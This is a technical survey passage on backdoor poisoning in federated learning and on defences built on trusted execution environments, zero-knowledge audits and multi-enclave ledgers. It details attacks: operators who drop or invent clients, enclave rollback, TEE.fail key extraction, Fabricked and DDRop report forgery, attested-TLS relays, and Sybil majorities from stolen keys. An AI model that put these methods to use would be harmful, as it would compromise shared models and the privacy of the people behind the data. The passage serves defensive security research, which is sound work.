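The record binds each training example to a signed original and a known operation. Its value depends on which operations the program permits. A client allowed to draw on images could have the enclave add a red rectangle as a backdoor trigger, and the enclave would correctly attest to that operation. A safe program would allow only a short list of operations and fix their settings. Otherwise the client could, for example, crop each photo differently to remove whatever contradicts the label.

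The client still chooses which photos to submit. The records show that each submitted photo is genuine, but not that the client submitted every photo it took. A client can leave out all its correctly labelled examples of a rare input and keep the mislabelled ones. To prevent this, the camera would have to number its photos, and the program would have to require an explanation for every gap. People often delete photos for innocent reasons, so this seems realistic only for devices such as fixed roadside cameras.

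### Audits over committed data

ZKAudit instead lets outsiders ask questions about the hidden data. A federated learning client could take the role of the company that trains the model, although ZKAudit was not designed for federated learning.

The trainer commits to each example separately and publishes the commitments. A public source of random numbers then sets the order in which training uses the examples, so the trainer cannot pick an order that favours some of them. The trainer proves each training step and publishes a commitment to the final parameters θ. Afterwards, a user can send an audit function F. The trainer returns F(D, θ), where D is the training data, with a proof that it used the same data and parameters as in training.

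The trainer commits to its data before the auditor asks a question, so it cannot prepare a special clean dataset for the audit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues consider questions such as whether the data include copyrighted works. A federated server would want to ask whether the data include poisoned examples, but that question is hard to write as a function.

If the server knew the trigger, F could count the images that contain it. A real server doesn't know it, and the results of Tusar and Sazid show how much a defence can owe to that knowledge. Without it, the server could ask how often the labels disagree with a reference model M:

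F(D) = (number of examples (x, y) in D with M(x) ≠ y) / (number of examples in D).

Suppose a client has 500 examples, 39 of them mislabelled, and M disagrees with 5% of honest labels. The audit finds about 62 disagreements (39 poisoned examples and 23 honest ones) instead of the 25 expected from a clean dataset. This excess would be easy to spot if every honest client had a disagreement rate near 5%, but one with unusual data might have a rate of 15%, or 75 examples. A limit high enough to admit that client would also admit the attacker. Non-IID data therefore causes the same problem for the audit as for filters that inspect updates. The audit also wouldn't count a photo with a true label and a real red rectangle as a disagreement.

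The cleaning methods in ProtegoFed and SCRUB-FL could also serve as audit functions. An attacker who knows the function can privately test datasets against it before committing to a dataset, so the server would do better to choose randomly among several functions after the client commits.

Audits can also compromise privacy. ZKAudit reveals only the output of F, but that output can be sensitive. If F tests whether a hospital's dataset contains a certain person's record, its output reveals what federated learning is supposed to protect. The clients, or somebody they trust, would have to approve each function.

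Proving also takes a lot of computation. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed for phones, proving a training step on one image took between 47.5 seconds at the lowest numerical precision tested and 328.3 seconds at the highest. At those rates, one pass over 2,560 images would take between 34 hours and almost ten days. A TEE could run the same audit as an attested task, like the cleaning task in VerifiableFL, at close to normal speed.

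### Combining attested training with a filter

Each of these measures makes poisoning more work, but none makes premise 3 false. A server could therefore both attest the training and run a statistical filter on the updates.

Attestation and filters should help each other. Filters have the most trouble with attackers who shape an update to pass them, and attestation stops clients from doing that directly. It also makes honest updates easier to compare, since every client has used the same program and settings, so the updates can differ only because of the data and the random choices. If the updates must stay hidden from the server, the filter can run in an enclave.

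Lian and colleagues came fairly close to testing this combination, but used no attestation. They ran several filters against the four attackers described above, who did not scale their updates. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, these attackers trained for as long as honest clients. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum, kept the eight best-scoring of ten updates in each round.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
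|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| Clipping with noise | 0.4% | 66.2% | 71.5% |
| FLAME | 0.1% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| FLTrust | 0.2% | 2.7% | 20.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.2% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The three filters almost eliminated the backdoor on the two simpler datasets, where the attackers did nothing that attestation would have prevented. The filters were less successful on CIFAR-10, but there the attackers did extra training.

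BackFed's results are much less encouraging. On CIFAR-10, FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and the fixed patch still had a success rate of 84.2%. Multi-Krum reduced that rate to 12.2%, but BackFed gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. In BackFed, 10% of clients were malicious instead of 4%, and they poisoned four times as much of each batch. Either difference, or the implementation, could explain FLAME's failure. Against the edge-case backdoor on FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught only 2.1% of the malicious updates, even with that information.

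Neither study tested an attacker who chose its data to get past the filter. Lian and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attacks, and BackFed assumes that the attacker doesn't know the server's aggregation rule. Sentinel's tests did enforce the training, but they included no attacker who poisoned the data beforehand.

A direct test would force every client to run the official program and let an attacker with full knowledge of the filter choose any dataset. It would need to include a rare-input backdoor and an optimised trigger such as IBA, which kept a 100% success rate against all six filters that BackFed tested on CIFAR-10. It would also need to count how many honest clients with unusual data the filter excludes, because those clients hold the examples that could contradict the attacker's.

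## Can clients verify what the server does with their updates?

A filter protects the model only if the server runs it on the right updates. Almost all server-side defences assume that it does. A hospital that returns an honest update receives a new global model in the next round, but it normally cannot check how the server produced that model.

### What a malicious server can do

A malicious server can skip the filter and average all the updates. It can also plant a backdoor by training the averaged model on poisoned examples before sending it out. This requires no malicious clients, and the clients are unlikely to notice because the model still works normally on clean data.

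A more careful server can run the filter correctly but manipulate its inputs. Suppose 20 clients send updates and six of them are malicious. A filter such as FLAME can rely on the honest majority of 14. If the server drops nine of the honest updates, the malicious updates outnumber the honest ones by six to five. If it instead adds nine updates from invented clients, the false updates outnumber the honest ones by 15 to 14. The server can also select mostly malicious clients for the round. In each case the filter runs as designed but may keep the wrong cluster.

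Clients can detect a server that sends them different models by comparing signed hashes of the global model. This comparison doesn't reveal a backdoor when every client gets the same backdoored model, because the hashes match.

### Aggregation inside an enclave

If the server combines the updates inside a TEE, clients can at least check which program does it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *SEAR*, built an early system of this kind on Intel SGX. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) describes its key idea as a secure channel that each client sets up with the server's enclave through remote attestation. With a standard key exchange, a round works like this:

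1. The enclave picks a secret number b and publishes gᵇ, using the same kind of arithmetic as Schnorr's protocol.
2. The client requests an attestation report. It checks that the measurement matches the published aggregation program and that the report contains a hash of gᵇ.
3. The client picks its own secret a and sends gᵃ. Both sides can now calculate gᵃᵇ, which serves as their shared key, but the operator cannot.
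4. The client encrypts its update with this key and sends it to the server, which passes it to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the updates, runs the filter, averages the updates that pass and releases only the result.

The hash in step 2 prevents the operator from replacing gᵇ with its own number. Without the hash, the operator could share a key with the client, read the update and encrypt it again for the enclave.

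An enclave largely resolves the conflict between secure aggregation and inspection. It can read each update, so it can calculate distances or compare directions, while the operator sees only encrypted messages and the final average.

The choice of filter still affects privacy. Krum outputs a single client's update, so an enclave that runs Krum gives the operator one client's complete update every round, although without the client's name. A filter that averages many updates reveals much less.

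Memory was the main practical problem for SEAR. Older SGX processors reserved only about 128 megabytes for enclaves, while 50 updates with a million parameters each take up 200 megabytes. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues therefore developed two ways of storing the updates and used sampling to reduce the work of detecting malicious ones. On a local network, SEAR was four to six times faster than an earlier secure aggregation system that did not protect against malicious clients. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* applies the same idea to a blockchain whose programs run in TEEs, with a choice of Krum, the trimmed mean or the median.

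### What attesting the code leaves open

The attestation report covers the program, but the operator still controls the network and the disk. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an operator can use this control to manipulate an enclave that runs the right code.

The operator can't read or forge a client's encrypted messages, but it can block them. The enclave can't distinguish a blocked client from a phone that lost its connection. Federated learning has to tolerate dropouts, so the enclave usually continues without the missing updates. The operator can therefore still drop the nine honest updates in the example above. It can also invent clients unless the enclave accepts only registered keys.

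An operator who controls the disk can carry out a rollback attack. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it saves its state in an encrypted file outside the TEE, a process called sealing. The encryption prevents the operator from reading or editing the file. But an old file is as valid as the latest one, so the operator can restart the enclave from an earlier state.

An operator can use rollback to repeat the enclave's random selection of clients until it gets a selection it wants. In the earlier CrowdGuard example, a random draw of 50 from 1,000 clients, 40% of them malicious, gives the attackers a majority about 5% of the time. If the operator restarts the enclave whenever a draw doesn't produce a malicious majority, it needs about 20 draws on average to get one, and it can do this in every round.

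A rare-input backdoor may need even fewer attempts. In the earlier example, only five honest clients had a correctly labelled copy of the rare input, and 59% of random 100-client rounds included none of them. An operator who could redraw the round would need fewer than two draws on average to exclude all five. The operator would have to know which clients to avoid, but Wu and colleagues point out that an operator can learn about clients' data by repeating a round with different clients excluded and comparing the resulting models.

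Repeating the aggregation also exposes individual updates. If A is the average of all k updates and B is the average without client j, then client j's update is

uⱼ = kA − (k − 1)B.

If three clients send the values 5, 7 and 9, the average is 7. Without the third client, the average is 6. From these two averages, the operator can calculate the third client's update as 3 × 7 − 2 × 6 = 9, even though the enclave has released only averages.

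With Krum, the enclave releases an individual update anyway, and the operator can find its sender by removing clients one at a time until the result changes. Wu and colleagues say that identifying everyone could take a factorial number of attempts. That is far too high, because the operator can remove each client once it has identified it. For 50 clients, this takes at most 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 attempts. (A change in the result isn't perfect evidence, since removing one client can also alter the scores of others.)

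### A ledger kept by several enclaves

DIST-FL replaces the single enclave with 2f + 1 servers, up to f of which can be malicious. Each server has its own TEE. The enclaves jointly maintain a ledger that they can add to but not rewrite, based on an existing system called Nimble. An enclave that restarts from an old file can then use the ledger to detect that the file is out of date.

One server acts as leader in each round. Its enclave generates a random number, from which every server's enclave derives the same list of clients. To save time, the leader can record the next round's random number together with the current result. Once the number is in the ledger, the operator cannot draw another to replace it.

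The clients train and send their encrypted updates to the servers. Before combining them, the leader sends the other servers a bitmap, a row of ones and zeros that marks which updates it has received. The others send any it lacks and confirm that they have done so. The leader's enclave can start only when it has confirmations from f + 1 servers, where f is the maximum number of malicious servers. With five servers, for example, f is 2 and the leader needs three confirmations. At least one confirmation therefore comes from an honest server, so a malicious leader cannot leave out an honest client's update that has reached that server without being noticed.

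Finally, the leader's enclave filters and averages the updates, then records the encrypted result in the ledger before releasing it. If the operator later restarts that enclave from an old state, the ledger already contains a result for the round, so the enclave won't release another.

The servers could instead record every individual update, but they would have to copy far more data. Recording only the average is safe as long as the TEE works, because the attested program calculated it.

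### DIST-FL's tests and costs

Wu and colleagues compared DIST-FL with a single TEE under two attacks. In the first, the operator let through only 20 updates per round instead of 50. In the second, it excluded all clients with a certain kind of image, such as trucks. For the second attack, they measured accuracy only on the excluded kind of image.

| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy with one TEE | Accuracy with DIST-FL |
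|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer clients | CIFAR-10 | 72% | 86.6% |
| Fewer clients | FEMNIST | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Excluded clients | CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| Excluded clients | FEMNIST | 15.2% | 81.6% |

Selectively excluding clients left the model almost unable to recognise trucks, even though the enclave ran the correct code throughout. Neither attack planted a backdoor, so the tests support DIST-FL's control over who takes part but don't show how much that control helps a backdoor filter.

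Some details of the tests are unclear. Wu and colleagues write that these runs lasted 30 rounds, but two of DIST-FL's four results are identical to the paper's no-attack baselines, which took 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 500 on FEMNIST. The paper also describes FEMNIST as a collection of fashion images, a description that fits Fashion-MNIST better.

The researchers measured training time with 50 cloud machines in three cities. A single TEE needed about 1,210 seconds to reach 84.2% accuracy, and DIST-FL needed about 2,350 seconds to reach 84%. The claim in the abstract that DIST-FL matches the performance of a single TEE is true only of accuracy, because training took almost twice as long.

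The alternatives were much slower. When the servers had to agree on every individual update, the model had reached only 33% accuracy after 2,480 seconds. With secure multi-party computation, which needs no TEE, it had reached 39% after 2,097 seconds. DIST-FL's delay would matter less in a federation whose clients train for hours between rounds than it did here.

DIST-FL assumes that most of the servers are honest. This is plausible if five hospitals each run one server, but much less so if one company runs all five. The clients must also have authenticated identities, because otherwise an attacker could still add invented clients. An optional speed-up lets the leader proceed once it has many updates, without waiting for the other servers, but this removes the guarantee that every honest update is included.

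In BackFed's tests, an honest server ran the filters, and the edge-case backdoor still got past Krum on FEMNIST. Wu and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that running a standard filter inside the enclave readily neutralises attacks by clients.

### Letting clients audit a small TEE

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) presents a different design that a company running all the servers could use. It needs only one server with a TEE and relies on randomly chosen clients to check that the server hasn't gone back to an old state.

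In each round, the server gives the enclave the saved state and the inputs for the aggregation. Randomly selected clients audit the state using remote attestation. If they approve it, the enclave produces a proof, which the server stores with the new state on an ordinary disk. The enclave completes the aggregation only after clients have verified the proof.

The design must also stop forking attacks, in which the server starts two copies of the enclave from the same state and shows each copy to different clients. Ruling out forks with certainty would require all clients to agree on the state in every round, which is too slow for millions of phones. The random audit instead leaves a forged state with a very small chance of passing, 10⁻⁸ in the paper's example.

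If 10% of clients are malicious and a forged state passes only when every auditor is malicious, eight auditors reduce its chance of passing to 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. If half of the clients are malicious, 27 auditors are needed to make the chance that low. This calculation is simplified, and a real system may need more auditors because some can go offline.

The audit thus replaces DIST-FL's assumption that most servers are honest with an assumption about the clients, and a server that could create unlimited fake clients would eventually control the audit too. In return, the trusted program is small, which makes it easier to verify, and the system can recover if the TEE crashes. DIST-FL's ledger is based on Nimble, which cannot guarantee recovery after most of its TEEs crash at once. In DIST-FL's tests, training stopped when eight of nine servers crashed together.

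The audit is meant to protect privacy. The system adds random noise that is correlated across rounds, so the enclave must store the earlier noise and a record of which clients took part. If the server could repeat a round with different clients, it could work out the noise and recover past updates. A consistent state would also prevent an operator from reselecting clients to favour a backdoor. But the system has to continue when clients drop out, and an audit of the state alone cannot show whether a missing client lost its connection or the operator blocked it.

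### Proving the result without a TEE

Clients can also ask the server for a cryptographic proof. In zkFL, a design from 2023, the server proves in every round that it added up the clients' updates correctly.

Pedersen commitments, which RoFL also uses, show why this is possible. Suppose three clients commit to the values 5, 7 and 9 with the random numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃. The product of their commitments is

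C₁C₂C₃ = g²¹hʳ, where r = r₁ + r₂ + r₃.

This product is a commitment to 21, the correct sum. A server that left out the third value and announced 12 would have to open the same product to 12, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

The check is reliable only if the list of commitments is accurate. Each client can confirm that its own commitment is listed, but excluding invented commitments requires signatures and an independent key directory. Clients need the same safeguards when they compare model hashes.

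A proof that the server summed the updates correctly does not protect against malicious updates. If a client commits to a backdoored update a hundred times the normal size, an honest server adds it to the sum, proves that the sum is correct and distributes the backdoored model.

*Kick Bad Guys Out!*, also from 2023, therefore has the server give clients a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the defence correctly. In this defence, the server removes suspicious updates only if it first finds signs of an attack. The proof would expose a server that skipped the filter or removed an honest update that the filter had accepted. It would not catch an attacker whose update passes the filter, and a server that controls who takes part can still manipulate the filter's input.

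As with CrowdGuard, such a proof can't replace an enclave that hides the updates, because the server has to see all of them to prove that it filtered them.

### What users of Google's and Meta's systems can check

In Google's training system for Gboard, phones upload encrypted data to enclaves on the server. The system builds on the design published two years earlier in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024).

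A key management service, which runs in its own cluster of TEEs, holds the decryption keys. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that the service's software and the access policy both appear in a public log. The policy contains the complete Python training program and the hashes of the enclave software that may run it. The service gives decryption keys only to enclaves that match the policy.

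An independent non-profit organisation operates the log. Anyone, including people whose phones do not take part, can read it, rebuild the software from its source code and compare the hashes. Users of Google's older system had no way to verify what the server ran, according to Daly and colleagues.

The key management service also limits rollback. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. A new enclave may resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it could then release a second version of a model that has already been released.

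These checks have limits. Google signs the policies, and a phone accepts any policy with a valid signature and an entry in the log. A harmful program would therefore be visible in the log, but somebody would have to notice it. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor, but the production system they describe did not do this. Users also have to trust the app that performs the checks, since it may contain proprietary code that outsiders cannot rebuild.

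Meta uses Intel SGX to collect statistics from phones, such as the average time people spend in an app. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with nearly 100 million Android devices. Each phone checks the hash of the enclave's program, the enclave's startup settings and its half of the key exchange, and sends nothing if any of them is wrong. The enclave only adds up the reports, suppresses results below a threshold and adds noise, so there is little code to audit. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a comparable Google system for statistics.

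Meta has a separate system for model training, called Papaya. According to Daly and colleagues, phones compute the updates and SGX enclaves on the server combine them. Eichner and colleagues write that Papaya does not let outsiders verify this, though they work for a competitor.

### Privacy guarantees that don't cover backdoors

Google's training system and Meta's statistics system both aim to protect privacy. According to Google's papers, its system provides differential privacy, which means that the training would be almost equally likely to produce the same model whether or not any one device took part. To achieve this, the program limits each device's contribution and adds noise.

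Eichner and colleagues designed their system so that this privacy guarantee holds even if every other participant is fake. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the operator chooses the participants. A backdoor filter such as FLAME, however, fails once fake clients outnumber real ones. Wu and colleagues list Google's 2024 design as protected against repeated aggregation but open to biased client selection.

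The operator has other ways to insert a backdoor. When Google's training programs start, they can load additional data from the operator, such as model weights, that doesn't have to appear in the public log. The operator could load a model that already contains a backdoor, and the privacy guarantee would still hold. The enclave also releases the finished model to the operator unencrypted. Unless phones can compare the model they install with the one the enclave released, the operator could change it before they install it.

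Differential privacy gives some protection against malicious clients. In one of Google's tests, an English model trained on data from 11.8 million uploads, with 6,500 devices in each of 5,000 rounds. No device took part more than three times, so one malicious phone could have had very little influence. But the limit applies to each device separately, and an attacker who supplied 1% of the uploads would have had about 65 devices in an average round. Daly and colleagues measured privacy, typing quality and the number of devices reached, but did not test how well the model resists poisoned data.

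## How can attestation itself be forged or misled?

Designs that attest clients' training assume that a malicious client can't make its own hardware produce a false report. But chipmakers design server TEEs to withstand hostile software, and largely exclude physical attacks from what they protect against. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel writes that if an attacker has physical access, the memory encryption behind its server version of SGX offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection. The company advises anyone relying on a platform to understand how it is physically protected.

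### Why a client's owner is a harder case than a cloud operator

Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that server TEEs depend on the data centre's operator for physical security, yet many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. Their examples include blockchain systems that anyone can join by presenting a valid attestation report. A federated-learning server that admits any attested client would have much the same problem.

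A cloud company that attacks its customers' virtual machines risks its contracts and reputation, and a rogue employee has to reach the right rack unnoticed. The owner of a federated client can open the case, take as long as they like and ruin a few machines while learning how to attack them. They also control the hypervisor and the board's firmware, so they already have the administrator privileges that some attacks require.

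Hospitals fall in between. A hospital has a licence to lose, and most of its staff have no reason to sabotage a model. But its server room is probably less secure than a commercial data centre, and one dishonest administrator with access to the room may be enough to carry out an attack. A phone's owner may be anonymous and can buy more phones. The attacks below target server processors and do not apply directly to phones, but consumer hardware can have weaker protection. Jacobs reports in *AMD quietly disabled RAM encryption on some Ryzen CPUs* that some consumer processors lost memory encryption after a firmware update, while AMD's business processors kept it.

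### Three recent attacks

TEE.fail, Fabricked and DDRop can each produce a false attestation report with a valid signature, but they break different properties.

| Attack | Property that failed | Access needed | Products affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Confidentiality of memory, including an attestation key | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Out of scope for both makers |
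| Fabricked (April 2026) | Integrity of the table that controls access to memory | Control of the hypervisor and board firmware, no physical access | AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware updates |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Freshness of memory | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Out of scope for both makers |

### TEE.fail and the stolen key

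The memory encryption in these server processors is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. Someone who can observe the traffic between the processor and its memory can recognise repeated values and infer secrets from them. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues needed less than $1,000.

Researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's report-signing keys from a fully updated Intel server. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report without a TEE. A malicious client with such a key could put the official training program's measurement in a report, along with the server's nonce. The certificates would lead back to Intel, and every check would pass. The client could then submit an update a hundred times the normal size and claim that honest training produced it.

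Training on a protected GPU doesn't necessarily help. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running their programs outside any TEE, and could present an attestation from a different computer as their own.

Researchers extracted a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's processors, but they do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. The VerifiableFL prototype keeps its signing key in this kind of virtual machine, so a similar attack might extract it.

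Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update.

### Fabricked and its successors

*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes an attack that needs no physical access. When an AMD server starts, a separate security processor sets up a table that records who may access each page of memory. The researchers found that malicious board firmware could keep the table's entries from reaching memory without the security processor detecting it. The hypervisor could then read and change a protected virtual machine, and forge its attestation report.

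This attack is within AMD's threat model, which treats both the hypervisor and the board firmware as untrusted. A federated client's owner controls both, so they can carry out the attack without a break-in or special equipment.

The researchers informed AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists updates, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025, for four series of EPYC server processors, although its description of the flaw mentions only some products based on Zen 5, a recent processor design. It also gives the minimum firmware version that verifiers should require in attestation reports. A federated-learning server that checks this number can refuse clients that haven't installed the fix. It has to use the right minimum for each series, because the numbering differs.

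An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse*, had corrupted the same table, and attacks of this kind continued after the fix. *Mior* (2026) again interferes with the path between the security processor and memory, gets past the initialisation checks and can forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered it in November, several months after AMD's bulletin on Fabricked. Requiring a minimum version protects against the flaws AMD has fixed so far, which may not include the one an attacker is using.

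### DDRop and the missing freshness

Memory encryption on these servers can show that a value is validly encrypted, but not that it is the latest value. If a program replaces a 7 with a 0 but the write never reaches memory, the next read returns the old 7, which decrypts correctly. An attacker can exploit the same weakness on disk by rolling back an enclave's saved file, a problem that DIST-FL addresses with a ledger.

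*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) drops writes to memory using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The parts cost $159. An attacker needs physical access to the machine once, to install the interposer, and can do the rest in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that this is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data.

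On TDX, the researchers could change the recorded launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, so that it received a validly signed report with the measurement of a legitimate program. This is the most worrying of their results for federated learning, because a malicious client wants to lie about its own virtual machine, whereas a cloud customer mainly fears that the host will tamper with the customer's.

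TDX has a stronger, optional mode called cryptographic integrity. De Meulemeester and colleagues could read another customer's virtual machine only in the default mode, but they could forge the measurement of their own virtual machine in both modes. A federated-learning server that required the stronger mode would therefore still accept the forged report.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited and that no simple software patch is possible. According to the article, both companies accept the findings but consider the attack outside their threat models. Stale data can also be a problem without physical access. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes research in which a malicious hypervisor makes the security processor read outdated memory, which could undermine SEV-SNP's integrity.

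The integrity-only enclaves proposed for VerifiableFL would not escape Fabricked and DDRop, because both attacks change what the hardware does or records.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A report can be genuine and still mislead the verifier if it comes from a different machine. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects a channel but does not show what program is at the other end. Attested TLS adds an attestation report for this purpose. Many implementations send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. In simplified form, the report covers

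H(m, N, p)

where H is a hash function, m is the program's measurement, N is the verifier's nonce and p is a temporary public key that the program uses in the handshake. An attacker who obtains the matching private key can set up the connection and pass on the enclave's report. The verifier believes it is talking to the enclave but is talking to the attacker.

Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet found this relay attack with ProVerif, a program that checks protocols automatically, and first reported it to a vendor in October 2025. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI acknowledges that its own confidential computing platform is vulnerable and names Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as also affected. The flaw in Cocos AI is CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) says it affects versions 0.4.0 to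 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

By September, IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), an internet draft about the problem, listed 14 published advisories with severity scores ranging from 6.3 to critical. Some describe the same flaw, as Cocos AI's own advisory and the CVE record do.

The attack is not trivial, because the attacker has to extract the temporary key from the TEE. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, this takes physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack. A client's owner already has physical access, and software alone may also be enough. *SKYFALL*, for example, allows privileged software to recover secrets from SEV-SNP virtual machines.

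Sardar's *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says that the evidence has to be bound to the TLS connection itself. The report would then cover

H(m, N, p, e)

where e is a value that both ends derive from the secrets of that particular connection. If an attacker sits in the middle, there are two connections with two different values of e, and the verifier finds a mismatch. For systems that have not made this change, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures such as current firmware and stricter attestation policies, but says that none is a complete workaround.

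Sentinel and VerifiableFL sign a hash of the update, so an attacker who takes over the connection cannot swap the update without invalidating the signature. But if the attestation report doesn't identify the client, a relay could still let one genuine enclave train on behalf of ten registered clients. The attacker would need only one TEE to get ten updates into the average, all produced by the official program from data the attacker chose.

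### What a correct measurement can hide

A correct measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is free of bugs. In mid-2025, Google reviewed Intel's TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages protected virtual machines, and found vulnerabilities in the latest production release. Intel has since fixed them, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Before the fixes, a machine running that release could have produced an accurate attestation report for vulnerable code.

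Training programs are especially exposed because a client supplies their input. If the program that loads images has a memory error that lets a malformed file take control of it, a malicious client can put such a file in its dataset. The measurement stays the same because the TEE took it before the program opened any files.

The server also has to decide which measurements to accept, which AMD leaves to whoever checks the report. The server can compute the expected hash itself if it can compile the source code into exactly the same program. Often it can't, because part of the code is secret or because the compiler inserts dates or file paths that change the hash. It then has to trust the vendor's claim about what the hash represents.

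The server's list of accepted hashes can grow quickly. If a federation allows five versions of the firmware, four of the operating system and three of the training program, and a single measurement covers all three, the list needs 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 hashes. An attacker will look for the weakest combination. If the server keeps an old version on the list so that a hospital that is slow to update can keep taking part, every malicious client can install that version too.

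Finally, a program can change after it is measured. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack in which the host redirects a program already running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released microcode updates in July and October 2025. In a federated client, such an attack could make the official training program skip a check or use a different value, even though the launch measurement is genuine. Fabricked can also switch on debug mode while a virtual machine is running, which lets the host look inside.

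### From one stolen key to a majority

A backdoor attacker who steals an attestation key no longer has to run the official program, so model replacement becomes possible again. If the server accepts every valid report as a separate client, the attacker can also pose as any number of clients.

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together, and one of them is malicious. It uses a stolen key to register 19 invented hospitals. The server then has 39 attested clients, 20 malicious and 19 honest. FLAME would keep the larger cluster, which is the attacker's. CrowdGuard would accept the attacker's votes as the majority and also send the honest hospitals' models to fake enclaves, where the attacker can read them.

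A limit on the size of updates would still slow the attacker, but less than before. In the earlier example, five attackers among 100 clients needed eight rounds to reach a backdoored model. If 60 of the 100 clients are invented, they can move the model 12 times as far in each round, so one round is enough.

This is an ordinary Sybil attack, except that each false identity has what looks like proof of honest training. If the server dropped its other defences because it trusted the reports, it could be worse off than one that never used attestation. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, so it could still catch some of the false updates.

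### What registration and revocation can repair

Every report that the attacker's clients sign with keys from the same machine can be traced to that machine's certificate. A server can therefore count certificates instead of reports and allow only one client per machine. Intel suggests a related check, in which owners identify the platforms they control by their certificates. A federation could register every hospital's processors in advance and reject all others.

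Limiting the number of clients per device makes the attack much more expensive. Suppose a suitable machine costs $5,000 and the equipment for extracting a key costs $1,000. Without a limit, one machine can support a thousand fake clients for $6,000. With a limit of one client per machine, the attacker would need a thousand machines, which cost about $5 million. In a small federation, though, 19 extra machines cost only $95,000, so the federation's server should also require a credential from a licensing authority, as in the TBFL framework. If each hospital needs a licence, extra machines don't give the attacker extra votes.

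Even after a machine is registered, its owner can extract its key and sign a false report about an update. The signature then identifies who sent the update but doesn't prove how they produced it, so the server must again filter updates and rely on an honest majority.

Counting phones also creates a privacy problem, because a permanent hardware identity would let the server track each phone across rounds. A per-round tag like the one in BlocksecRT-DETR could enforce the limit without linking a phone's activity between rounds, provided each phone had only one secret.

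Revoking a stolen key requires somebody to notice the theft. If the same machine appears to train in two cities at once, its key has probably leaked. An attacker who uses a stolen key for only one client or one round may leave no such sign. The attestation report won't reveal the theft either, because Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's service classed as up to date.

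Revoking a key also doesn't undo what the attacker has already done. In tests by Lian and colleagues, a backdoor outlasted 100 rounds of honest training. The server therefore has to keep earlier versions of the model and a record of which machine contributed to each round, so that it can go back to the last version before the stolen key appeared. Doing so loses all honest training since that version.

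The server could instead reject every processor model with a known weakness. For Fabricked, it can require the updated firmware and readmit clients as they install it. No firmware update exists for TEE.fail, so the same policy would exclude all clients using three generations of Intel servers, including honest ones.

### Can better hardware close the gap?

Manufacturers sometimes mitigate attacks they don't promise to protect against. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD considers the attack out of scope but released firmware mitigations, and attested machines can show that they have them. These mitigations are valuable for federated learning because that processor signs the attestation reports.

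Stronger memory protection would address the causes more directly. Intel says that its cryptographic integrity mode helps against some earlier interposer attacks, but DDRop showed that it does not stop the owner from forging a measurement. Ensuring freshness would require the processor to keep track of the latest version of everything in memory. Older SGX processors for PCs had protection against replay, but could encrypt at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up replay protection to support up to a terabyte on servers, and getting both will take further research.

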